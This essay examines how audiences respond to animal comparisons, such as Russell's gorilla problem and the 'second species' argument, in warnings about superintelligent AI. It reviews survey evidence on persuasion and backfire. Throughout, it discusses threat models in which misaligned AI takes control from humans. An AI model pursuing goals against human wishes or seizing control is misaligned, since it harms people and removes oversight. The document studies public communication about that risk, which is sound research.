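# How audiences respond to animal comparisons in warnings about AI

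## What the comparison asks an audience to accept

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves, given that gorillas could not control humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. It is an example of an animal comparison, a claim that superintelligent AI would be to humans what humans are to some animal, usually a gorilla, a chimpanzee or a pet. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who warn about it are mostly concerned with existential risk, which means human extinction or any permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The comparisons describe something nobody has encountered in terms of animals most people have seen. Researchers have barely studied whether they worry audiences, leave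 them unmoved or even comfort them.

Russell opens the book's fifth chapter by saying that the thought of anything more intelligent than us, robot or alien, brings on "a queasy feeling". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that if gorillas could tell us how they feel about this, the consensus would be "very negative indeed", because their species has essentially no future except the one that humans "deign to allow". He does not want humans to be in the same position with respect to machines. Scott Emmons, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, quotes the passage in full as a good example of an expert sounding like a human being.

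### The steps of the inference

A listener who comes away from the comparison worried about AI has accepted four claims, whether or not the speaker spelled them out:

1. Humans control what happens to the animal.
2. Humans have that control because of their superior abilities.
3. AI will exceed humans in those abilities, and so will control what happens to humans.
4. What then happens to humans will be bad.

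*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) states the first three claims in one sentence: intelligence gives humans power over other species, humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, and they will then have to retain power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) calls this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

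Critics mostly dispute the link between ability and control. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a group that studies the future of AI, lists three objections of this kind. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Calculators are better than humans at arithmetic but do not dominate them either, so anyone making the argument needs to specify which abilities count. And humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and to store what they learn. This last objection probably changes the argument more than it defeats it, because software can also do both.

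Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. That does little to help chimpanzees, since humans still have control over them. The comparison therefore requires an audience to accept only that AI will be better at whatever gives humans control, not that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

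The larger gap is between the third claim and the fourth, because being in control does not determine how a party will behave. Longer versions of the argument fill this gap with a claim about goals. Ngo's warning applies only if the AIs "don't want to obey us", and the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* gives reasons to expect that: human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Russell's 2022 essay defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and attributes the danger to a highly competent machine whose objective people have specified badly.

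A one-sentence comparison to gorillas has no room for the full argument. In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this version very far from airtight but uses it when there is room for only two sentences. A version that short leaves out the claim about the AI's goals, so listeners have to rely on their own picture of the animal's life instead.

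### Different animals, different endings

In Russell's comparison, gorillas live at the discretion of humans, and Russell says they would resent it. A speaker in a Big Think video also uses gorillas but explains their decline by saying that humans never conspired against them and "just don't care about them enough". The speaker says an AI that did not care about humans would win in the same way. This is one of the few short versions of the comparison that fully state the last step, from gorillas to AI.

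Chimpanzees usually illustrate a narrower point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in a 2015 talk why chimpanzees had not flicked the off switch on humanity, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He thereby explained why control would be hard to win back, but not what life without it would be like. Carlsmith doesn't address this either in his one-line version, that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Russell does, by mentioning chimpanzees together with the species that humans have already wiped out.

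The comparison to pets has a different ending. An owner feeds the animal, houses it and pays the vet, but also decides where it lives, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. A speaker who says that humans might become pets may be referring to the owner's control, while an audience may think of the care.

One could answer that dependence is bad even under a kind owner. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a version of this argument in which ants were able to align humans with their interests. Conitzer imagines memoirs by humans devoted to ants and concludes that no arrangement looks completely satisfactory from the ants' side. This argument gives a reason to worry about benevolent AI too, but it takes a chapter to set out, and the word "pet" alone does not convey it to a listener.

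Nature also includes relationships between species that don't alarm people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Bostrom's fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. The post grants that AI might turn out to be the owl, but says that there are many other analogies, including mutualism, in which both species benefit, and that the question is which is more likely. An animal comparison cannot answer that question, because the speaker assumes an answer when choosing the animal.

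Suppose two listeners, Ruth and Daniel, hear a radio guest say that superintelligent AI would be to us what we are to gorillas. Beforehand, both put the chance of AI ending up in control of humanity at 30% and rate that prospect 6 on a scale where 10 is the worst outcome imaginable. The guest persuades both to raise their estimate to 50%. Ruth, thinking of poachers and felled forest, now rates the prospect 9, while Daniel, thinking of the wardens who guard some gorillas in reserves, rates it 3. Neither has misheard the guest or made a mistake in logic. They agree on the first three claims, but each has supplied a different fourth. A survey that measured only the perceived likelihood of AI control would count both listeners as persuaded, while one that measured only how bad they thought it would be would find an average of 6 before and after, and might report no effect.

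### Four outcomes that people call backfire

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public around AI risk, contends that people "simply don't react well" to hearing about existential risk from AI. A poor reaction could be any of four things, which people tend to call "backfire" even though each has to be measured differently.

The comparison may have no effect. To show this, a researcher needs to give one group a warning with the comparison and another group the same warning without it, with enough people in both to rule out any difference large enough to matter. A small study that finds no significant difference could still have missed one that matters. The researcher also has to check more than the average, which would not change if the comparison made half the audience think AI control would be worse and the other half think it would be less bad by the same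 amount.

Daniel's response is a benign reading, in which an audience takes the comparison to describe an acceptable or pleasant fate. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has spoken cheerfully in public about humans living as the pets of machines. To detect a benign reading, a survey needs to ask at least two questions, one on how likely AI control is and one on how good or bad life under it would be. It also helps to ask people to describe that life in their own words. Surveys on AI risk often ask respondents instead to state a probability of catastrophe, meaning the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. That figure can hide a benign reading, because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as disempowerment. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a survey by AI Impacts, complained that many things could count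 as being "substantially disempowered" without seeming particularly bad.

A listener who dismisses the warning as fiction either rejects the third claim, that AI will exceed human abilities, or doesn't take the subject seriously at all, and so never considers the fourth. To study this reaction, a researcher needs to ask whether superintelligence seems possible, the scenario realistic and the speaker credible, then compare the answers with those of people who heard the warning without the animal. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether the gorilla or the superintelligence made the warning sound like fiction. The gorilla may even make the warning easier to take seriously. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) finds that Russell's book makes the risk "not sound weird", whereas Bostrom's earlier book on superintelligence was broadcasting a "crazy-sounding warning". That is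 one well-informed reader's impression of a whole book by a famous professor, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to a single comparison made by a stranger.

Sorting open-ended answers by theme can reveal both benign readings and dismissal. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities grouped and counted people's reasons for rejecting a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. Rejection of the idea that AI would cause extinction made up 23.4% of the reasons, the belief that AI would stay under human control made up 8.8%, and the belief that AI was not capable of causing harm made up 5%. The same method would work for an AI warning that uses a gorilla comparison, with one theme for "that would not be so bad" and another for "that only happens in films".

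A warning about AI backfires, in the strict sense, when it measurably lowers concern among people who see it, relative to people who don't. Benign readings and dismissal are thoughts a listener has, and they could cause backfire but don't have to. Someone who was never worried about AI may find the gorilla's life acceptable and remain as unworried as before.

### Why backfire needs a comparison group

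This definition of backfire is stricter than the usual one. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) review studies of fact-checkers correcting false beliefs. They say a correction backfires when the people who saw it believe the falsehood more than people who didn't see it, or more than they did before. But they also give good reasons to distrust the comparison with earlier answers.

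People's answers to the same question vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who says 60% on Monday may say 45% on Friday without having heard anything about AI in between. Extreme answers are the most likely to be partly accidental, so they tend to move toward the average when the question is asked again. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warn that social psychologists pay this effect too little attention. Suppose that the average stated probability of catastrophe in a sample is 20% on both occasions, with the same spread of answers, and that a subgroup of worried people starts at 60%. If the correlation between the two rounds of answers is 0.40, the subgroup's expected second answer is 20 + 0.40 × 40, or 36%, a fall of 24 points without any message. With a correlation of 0.85, the expected answer is 54%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues use the same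 two correlations in a simulation to show how an unreliable question can make a message appear to backfire.

They also found the pattern in published work, where 37% of measures that relied on a single question showed backfire, against 8% of measures that combined several. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) then tested the explanation directly. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Some saw corrections after their first ratings. No claim backfired more among people who saw the correction than among people who did not, and the claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). The result shows that a researcher could easily see backfire where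 there is none. It does not rule out backfire from an animal comparison, because corrections of false facts are not warnings about the future.

A comparison group shows how much answers drift without the warning. Suppose a researcher splits a sample at random, and average concern falls by 3 points in the half that hears the gorilla warning and by 5 in the half that reads something unrelated. A researcher who only compared the first half's answers before and after would conclude that the warning had backfired, even though it left people 2 points more concerned than they would have been. To attribute the result to the gorilla, the researcher needs a third group that hears the same warning without the animal.

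The best recent before-and-after study of a warning about superintelligence has no comparison groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people choosing a lower answer on a single question is well within what chance would produce, as the paper acknowledges, so this does not show that the event backfired with experts. The overall rise is harder to attribute to chance. The paper also acknowledges that social pressure may have contributed to it, since the audience had just spent an hour on the case for worry. Even a comparison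 group could not have shown which part of that hour persuaded people.

Almost no research tests animal comparisons directly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* put the second species argument to members of the public, but did not vary the animal. No published experiment appears to give people the same warning with and without the gorilla or the pet. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which varied whether the language made AI sound human. People answered questions about AI, read a packet of material and answered again. Four of the packets described one of two kinds of AI system, either with or without the humanlike language. A fifth contained articles on severe, large-scale risks, so that the researchers could check whether a single sitting of reading could change anyone's views.

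## A public test of the argument that AI would be a second species

Only one survey appears to have presented the second species argument to members of the public and recorded whether it changed their estimate of the risk. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and a guest writer, Nathan Young, ran it in 2024 while compiling a list of arguments that AI is an existential risk. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. In her September write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody analyzed the data carefully or checked for errors.

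About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They were recruited through Positly, an online platform for finding study participants. AI Impacts told a reader that the organizers had selected people for being in America and, as far as they remembered, for nothing else. The sample may therefore differ from the American public in age, education or interest in technology.

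Each participant first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, wrote what they thought of it and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Then they estimated the probability again. Comparing the two estimates shows whether an answer changed, but not whether the change lasted, because both were made in the same sitting.

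### What the argument said

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out the second species argument in four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
2. If another "species" turns up whose abilities exceed human ones, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
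4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

These steps do not mention gorillas, chimpanzees or pets, so participants had to think of an animal themselves or follow the reasoning without one. The survey therefore tests the argument behind animal comparisons more than the comparisons themselves.

The published list shows the argument beside a photograph of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. The caption describes how humans control the orangutan with far more complex tools, and includes the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Grace and Young do not say whether survey participants saw the picture. If they did, they saw a comparison close to Russell's gorilla problem along with the argument.

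The wording also changed during 2024. In a June copy of the list, AI Impacts still described human dominance over other species as including "sending them extinct". A separate AI Impacts page on the argument, last edited on August 9, keeps that phrase and concludes that humans would lose control of the future, which would then lose most of its value. The list that Grace and Young published on August 13 omits both the phrase and the conclusion. Participants probably read this shorter version or something close to it, because the survey report refers readers to AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* for the details of the arguments, and that list has the shorter wording.

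People who read the longer wording are told that the outcome is bad. The shorter one ends with domination, so its readers must judge for themselves what that would be like. The other two arguments about AI agents on the list both include a judgment of the outcome. One concludes that AIs will steer the future against human welfare, and the other that a future outside human control will probably be bad. Alongside the second species argument, AI Impacts quotes a passage by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He says that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, which is a reason to expect trouble that the four steps do not include.

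The survey question partly makes up for this, because it counts disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who fully accepted that AI will dominate humans should have answered close to 100%, even if they expected a comfortable life under it. But that depends on how they understood the question. The reader who complained that "substantially disempowered" was unclear also said that pairing it with extinction suggested something really bad. If Daniel, the radio listener who thought of wardens looking after gorillas, read the question that way, he could accept every step of the argument without changing his estimate.

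### How far the answers moved

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Excluding a control argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were fairly high. They averaged 24%, above the median of 11%, because a minority of people gave very high numbers.

With 500 participants, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The evidence that the arguments raised concern at all is therefore suggestive at best. Individual changes were also larger than the 1.3-point average, which would result if, for example, those who moved up did so by 14 points each and those who moved down by 10.

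Some of this movement came from how participants entered their estimates, not from persuasion. Each participant typed a number, dragged a slider or pressed a button for a range. Estimates made with sliders moved much more in both directions. Grace attributes this to how hard it is to hit the same number again if you don't remember it. A person who wanted to repeat an answer of 30% and landed on 33% would count as having moved up.

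People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed a number, even before they had read any argument. Young suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed. The buttons also covered wide ranges, such as 5% to 25%, so a participant could change their estimate by several points and still press the same button. Grace was surprised that people with buttons still changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number.

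To include the buttons in the average, Grace and Young turned each range into a single figure using something like the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. For the range from 5% to 25%, that gives about 11%, whereas the midpoint is 15%. Moving up to that range from the "1 to 5%" button therefore counts as 9 points by their method and would count as 12 by midpoints. Both methods are defensible, but the 3-point difference is larger than the average rise in the survey, although it affects only the people who changed buttons.

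### The argument about music

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced all eleven with the same sentence, which described each as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the control's text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. If the real arguments persuade people, they should raise estimates more than the control does.

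The music argument came third from last at raising estimates, so two arguments about real dangers did worse. It came third from the top for being compelling, on a measure where all eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Grace took this as "a bit of a blow" to the idea that people can tell a real argument from noise. One reader of the report disagreed about the ratings, because respondents were asked how compelling the argument was, not how compelling it was as a reason to fear extinction, and the case that AI will contribute to music is a good one. That seems right, and it makes the ratings hard to use for the other arguments too.

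The objection does not apply to the probability estimates, where the control finished in the bottom three, as it should have. But this is weak evidence that the real arguments worked. If all eleven had the same effect, the control would still finish in the bottom three 27% of the time (three places out of eleven). The average rise of 1.3 points doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares people's second answers with their first, not with those of people who read about music. The control may also have had some effect of its own, since reading that music production is a threat to humanity may lead participants to think about musicians losing their work.

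### Where the second species argument ranked

The second species argument ranked in the middle. Grace says the three arguments that raised estimates most are about "normal human processes getting out of hand", and the next three, including this one, are about "bad new agents". The table groups all eleven arguments by how much they raised estimates, and the order within a group has no meaning.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | What it claims |
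|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | AI will give some people the power to create futures that most others would find catastrophic |
| Largest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Largest | Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for humans to make real choices |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate animals |
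| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Humans will build highly capable AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | Humans will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Small | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so they are likely to do things nobody wants |
| Small | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off |
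| Small | Large impacts | Anything that changes the world this much brings large risks |
| Small | Control | AI will contribute to music production |
| Smallest | Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability |

The survey was far too small to establish that warnings about people misusing AI work better than warnings about a new dominant species, though one reader of the report said that misuse is the argument they find most compelling to others.

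Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each. If 20% of a group that size raise their estimate, the standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 45, or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. When two groups of 45 are compared, the margin on the difference between them is nearly 17 points. Chance alone could therefore explain why 9 people raised their estimate in one group and 15 in another. Eleven arguments also make 55 pairs, so two or three pairs would probably differ by more than the margin even if every argument worked equally well.

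Averages are no more reliable, because one person can shift them in a small group. The report describes a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0% and explained that most people feel AI will be good for future technology. In a group of 45, that one answer lowers the average change by almost 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the overall rise. A researcher would need about 1,100 people per argument, or some 12,000 for the full list, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an argument that leads 20% of people to raise their estimates and one that leads 25% to do so.

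The expert opinion argument may have done poorly because of the number it used rather than because participants distrusted experts. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Most participants who typed a number or used a slider had probably started higher, so in an argument meant to worry them, they read that experts were less worried than they were. The second species argument contains no number that could pull estimates toward it. But another commenter noticed that the arguments on the list, including this one, lacked concrete examples and could seem incomplete. Mentioning gorillas would add a concrete example, so the survey may understate what an animal comparison can do, although readers might also think that a gorilla's life doesn't seem so bad.

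The same commenter, who knew the psychology of argumentation, doubted that probabilities were a good measure and suggested a scale from 0 to 10 instead. In some reasoning experiments, people who are told that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers say there is a fifty-fifty chance that a person picked at random is an engineer. The commenter also expected a live exchange to have a very different effect from reading. The before-and-after survey by Kestin and Soares provides slight evidence for this. About a third of their Harvard audience raised their estimate after an hour of discussion, compared with a fifth of the AI Impacts participants. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and the two surveys asked the question differently.

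### What happened when objections were attached

In the first round of the survey, counterarguments were listed beneath each argument. These had the largest effect in the survey, and Grace and Young later removed them. The published list for the second species argument has three counterarguments, two of which are versions of the previous section's objections about elephants and about human culture.

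The third is that the stronger party will be in control but won't necessarily drive the weaker one extinct. The evidence offered is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. This is a poor answer to the question that participants faced, since a colonized country has clearly been disempowered. The parallel is also doubtful, because colonized peoples were as intelligent as their colonizers, which helps to explain how they could win their independence, whereas the second-species argument assumes a lasting difference in ability. Still, the comparison gives worried readers a reason to think that people could survive domination, and some people may conclude the same from the animals that have survived alongside humans.

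Of the 40 people who read an argument with its counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimate had said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young cut the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

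With counterarguments, 17.5% of participants became more worried, close to the 20% in the main round. But 52.5% became less worried, compared with 15% in the main round, and 30% did not change their answer, compared with 65%. The counterarguments seem to have reduced worry in a large group of people who would otherwise have kept the same answer. They do not seem to have stopped many people from becoming more worried.

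This comparison is limited because Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to read an argument with or without objections, and the rounds may have differed in other ways. More people using sliders, for instance, would have produced more movement, though it would not have made so much of it downward. The result also combines all the arguments. If the 40 people were spread evenly over ten arguments, there would be four for each, too few to tell whether the objections to the second species argument had any effect.

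It is also unclear why the objections had this effect. Participants may have found them convincing, or they may have taken the mere presence of objections as a sign that the argument was weak. One reader proposed testing this by following each counterargument with a reply. If the estimates then stopped falling, that would suggest that people had been reacting to an unanswered objection. Public warnings often meet with objections too. A newspaper article that quotes someone making the gorilla comparison is likely to then quote a skeptic, so its readers are more like the 40 people in this group than the 500 in the main round. If those readers became less concerned, that would not show that the comparison had backfired, as the previous section defines it, because they would also have read the skeptic.

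### The missing repeat and the unread replies

By April 2026 AI Impacts had not posted a repeat of the survey on its blog. The closest later study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a similar aim but a different audience. A researcher emailed 1,090 AI specialists to learn which safety arguments they found most persuasive, and about 10% responded. Slate Star Codex's older *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* gives some evidence on how long such effects last. Readers of full essays on AI risk kept about two-thirds of their added concern for a month and remained more concerned than a control group. Those essays were much longer than four lines, so the finding may not apply to such short texts.

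Grace and Young posted their data in a spreadsheet, including everything participants wrote about the arguments, and invited others to analyze it. The replies from the 45 or so people who read the second species argument could show reactions that the probabilities don't. A researcher could sort them by theme, as Rethink Priorities did in its study, and count the benign readings and the dismissals. The counts would give only a rough answer. If none of the 45 people expressed a benign reading, the true share among people like them could still be as high as 6%, and some who had the thought might not have written it down.

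## Tests of extinction warnings against other messages

In the AI Impacts survey, the second species argument ranked in the middle of a list of arguments about AI risk. Larger studies have compared warnings of human extinction with warnings about jobs, children or biased software. These studies are relevant because an animal comparison, like an extinction warning, describes an unprecedented fate for all humanity at an unknown date. If people find extinction too remote to act on, they may feel the same about becoming like the gorillas. But extinction leaves nobody alive, while gorillas, chimpanzees and pets still exist and most listeners can picture one.

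### The lowest-ranked theme

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors report a survey of 1,063 people in the United States. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

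Jobs was the strongest theme on average, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, a single one can lower a theme's average. One message, which described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did this to mental health. Respondents chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. This is the only one of the 18 messages that the authors quote when they discuss the results. They kept the messages similar in length and conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation. That may be true of the approaches they tried, which included appeals to consensus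 and storytelling, but they don't list animal comparisons among them.

People may also pick a message as compelling without acting on it. In the authors' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to mobilize the public to demand regulation of AI. This gives little reason to distrust the ranking, since they are worried about extinction themselves and write that early warnings about it moved them to act. But it explains what they chose to measure. A message that persuades people without making them want to campaign serves the authors' purposes poorly, but it may work well for a speaker who only wants to be believed.

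### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings fail to mobilize people. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, an account of how people cope with knowing they will die, such reminders make people defend their existing worldview and reject the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. The third is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

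The authors acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their results don't fit the first barrier very well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did better too, even though that theme led focus group participants to talk about teenagers who had killed themselves.

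An animal comparison might avoid some of these barriers. It need not mention death, and a listener can follow it without imagining how fast AI will improve, although leaving that out also removes a reason for urgency. Whether it avoids the third barrier is harder to judge. People know gorillas and dogs from visiting zoos and owning pets, but to follow the comparison, listeners must imagine being in the animal's position, which they have never experienced.

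*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives a different version of the third barrier. It argues that stories need a victim to rescue or a community to protect, and extinction leaves neither. This objection applies less to animal comparisons, in which the weaker species usually survives, but that survival also lets readers interpret the comparison as benign.

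A resignation post from September 2026 casts some doubt on the claim that extinction warnings cannot mobilize anyone. Jacob Coxon, who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days and drew responses from politicians of both American parties. A nearly identical post by someone resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because opposition to data centers had become widespread by 2026, and partly to the tendency of popular posts to attract more attention. Views don't show that anyone was persuaded, but if timing matters this much, a ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date.

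### Ranking last without backfiring

A message can rank last and still persuade people. Suppose messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction would change the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12, 10, 8 and 6 percentage points in one town, and by 4, 2, 0 and −2 points in another. If people find a message compelling to the extent that it moves them, both towns will rank the messages in the same order, with extinction last, but the extinction message backfires only in the second town. Trippenbach and colleagues' method cannot distinguish between the two towns, because respondents had to name a least compelling message every time, even if they found all four compelling.

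A message's rank also depends on which other messages are tested. In March 2026 the British group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the results as an index on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Extinction came last again, but job losses, which ranked first in the American survey, scored far below environmental harm, which the American survey had not included.

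The essay treats the trial as strong evidence that extinction warnings don't move the public to act. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, apparently referring to the same trial, says the extinction argument "has largely failed". Both conclusions go beyond what the index shows. The extinction message scored 14, well behind the environmental one, but judging whether it failed would require the score of similar people who had read nothing about AI, which neither piece gives.

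Campaigners can also combine messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems and ending with future catastrophe. It is based on focus groups in which people turned a dial to rate what they heard.

### Extinction headlines and a control group

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group saw none. Each headline came with a short opening text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

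The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but that result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

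On this measure, the warnings made participants more worried instead of backfiring. Participants still rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, so they might well have put extinction second if asked to rank the two.

After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the capability question mixes how likely an outcome is with how large its effects would be, and they later asked about the two separately. But for effects, they asked how "significant" the impact would be, which is different from how bad it would be. Someone who read AI control of humanity as benign could call its impact enormously significant and still not mind it.

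The experiments mainly tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harms AI is already causing. The same criticism could apply to animal comparisons. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but raised their perceived likelihood. The drop in perceived impact narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no significant change in perceived impact or likelihood. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings would have fallen more consistently.

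In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, accepts this result as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals. But it leaves open whether warnings about the distant future affect research funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of newspaper readers could not determine.

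### The audience at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the kind of stark message that people will probably dismiss. In March 2026, a Harvard audience heard the case for that claim and became more worried on average. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book of that title, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his arguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin, who led the event, also surveyed the audience.

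Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. Once enough people moved above 60%, the median rose by 20 points, although most participants gave the same answer both times. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so an answer of 70% applies only under that assumption.

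Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. This fits with the arguments having had an effect, since they would be new to the first group and familiar to the second. But the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they hadn't known much before.

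Self-selection limits how far the result applies to other people. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters given the same statement in a 2023 national poll. The result therefore cannot refute the idea that people avoid reminders of death, because those who avoid them most would have stayed at home. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered beforehand but not afterwards. If some of them left unconvinced, the measured average rise is too high.

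The lack of a control group would be a problem even if the audience had perfectly represented the public. A researcher could create a control group by offering a second talk on another subject the same evening and randomly assigning ticket holders to one of the two.

### Vivid victims and personal stories

If extinction warnings are weaker because they are abstract, more concrete messages should work better. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested one way of making risks concrete. They wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, each with one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern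 before and after it.

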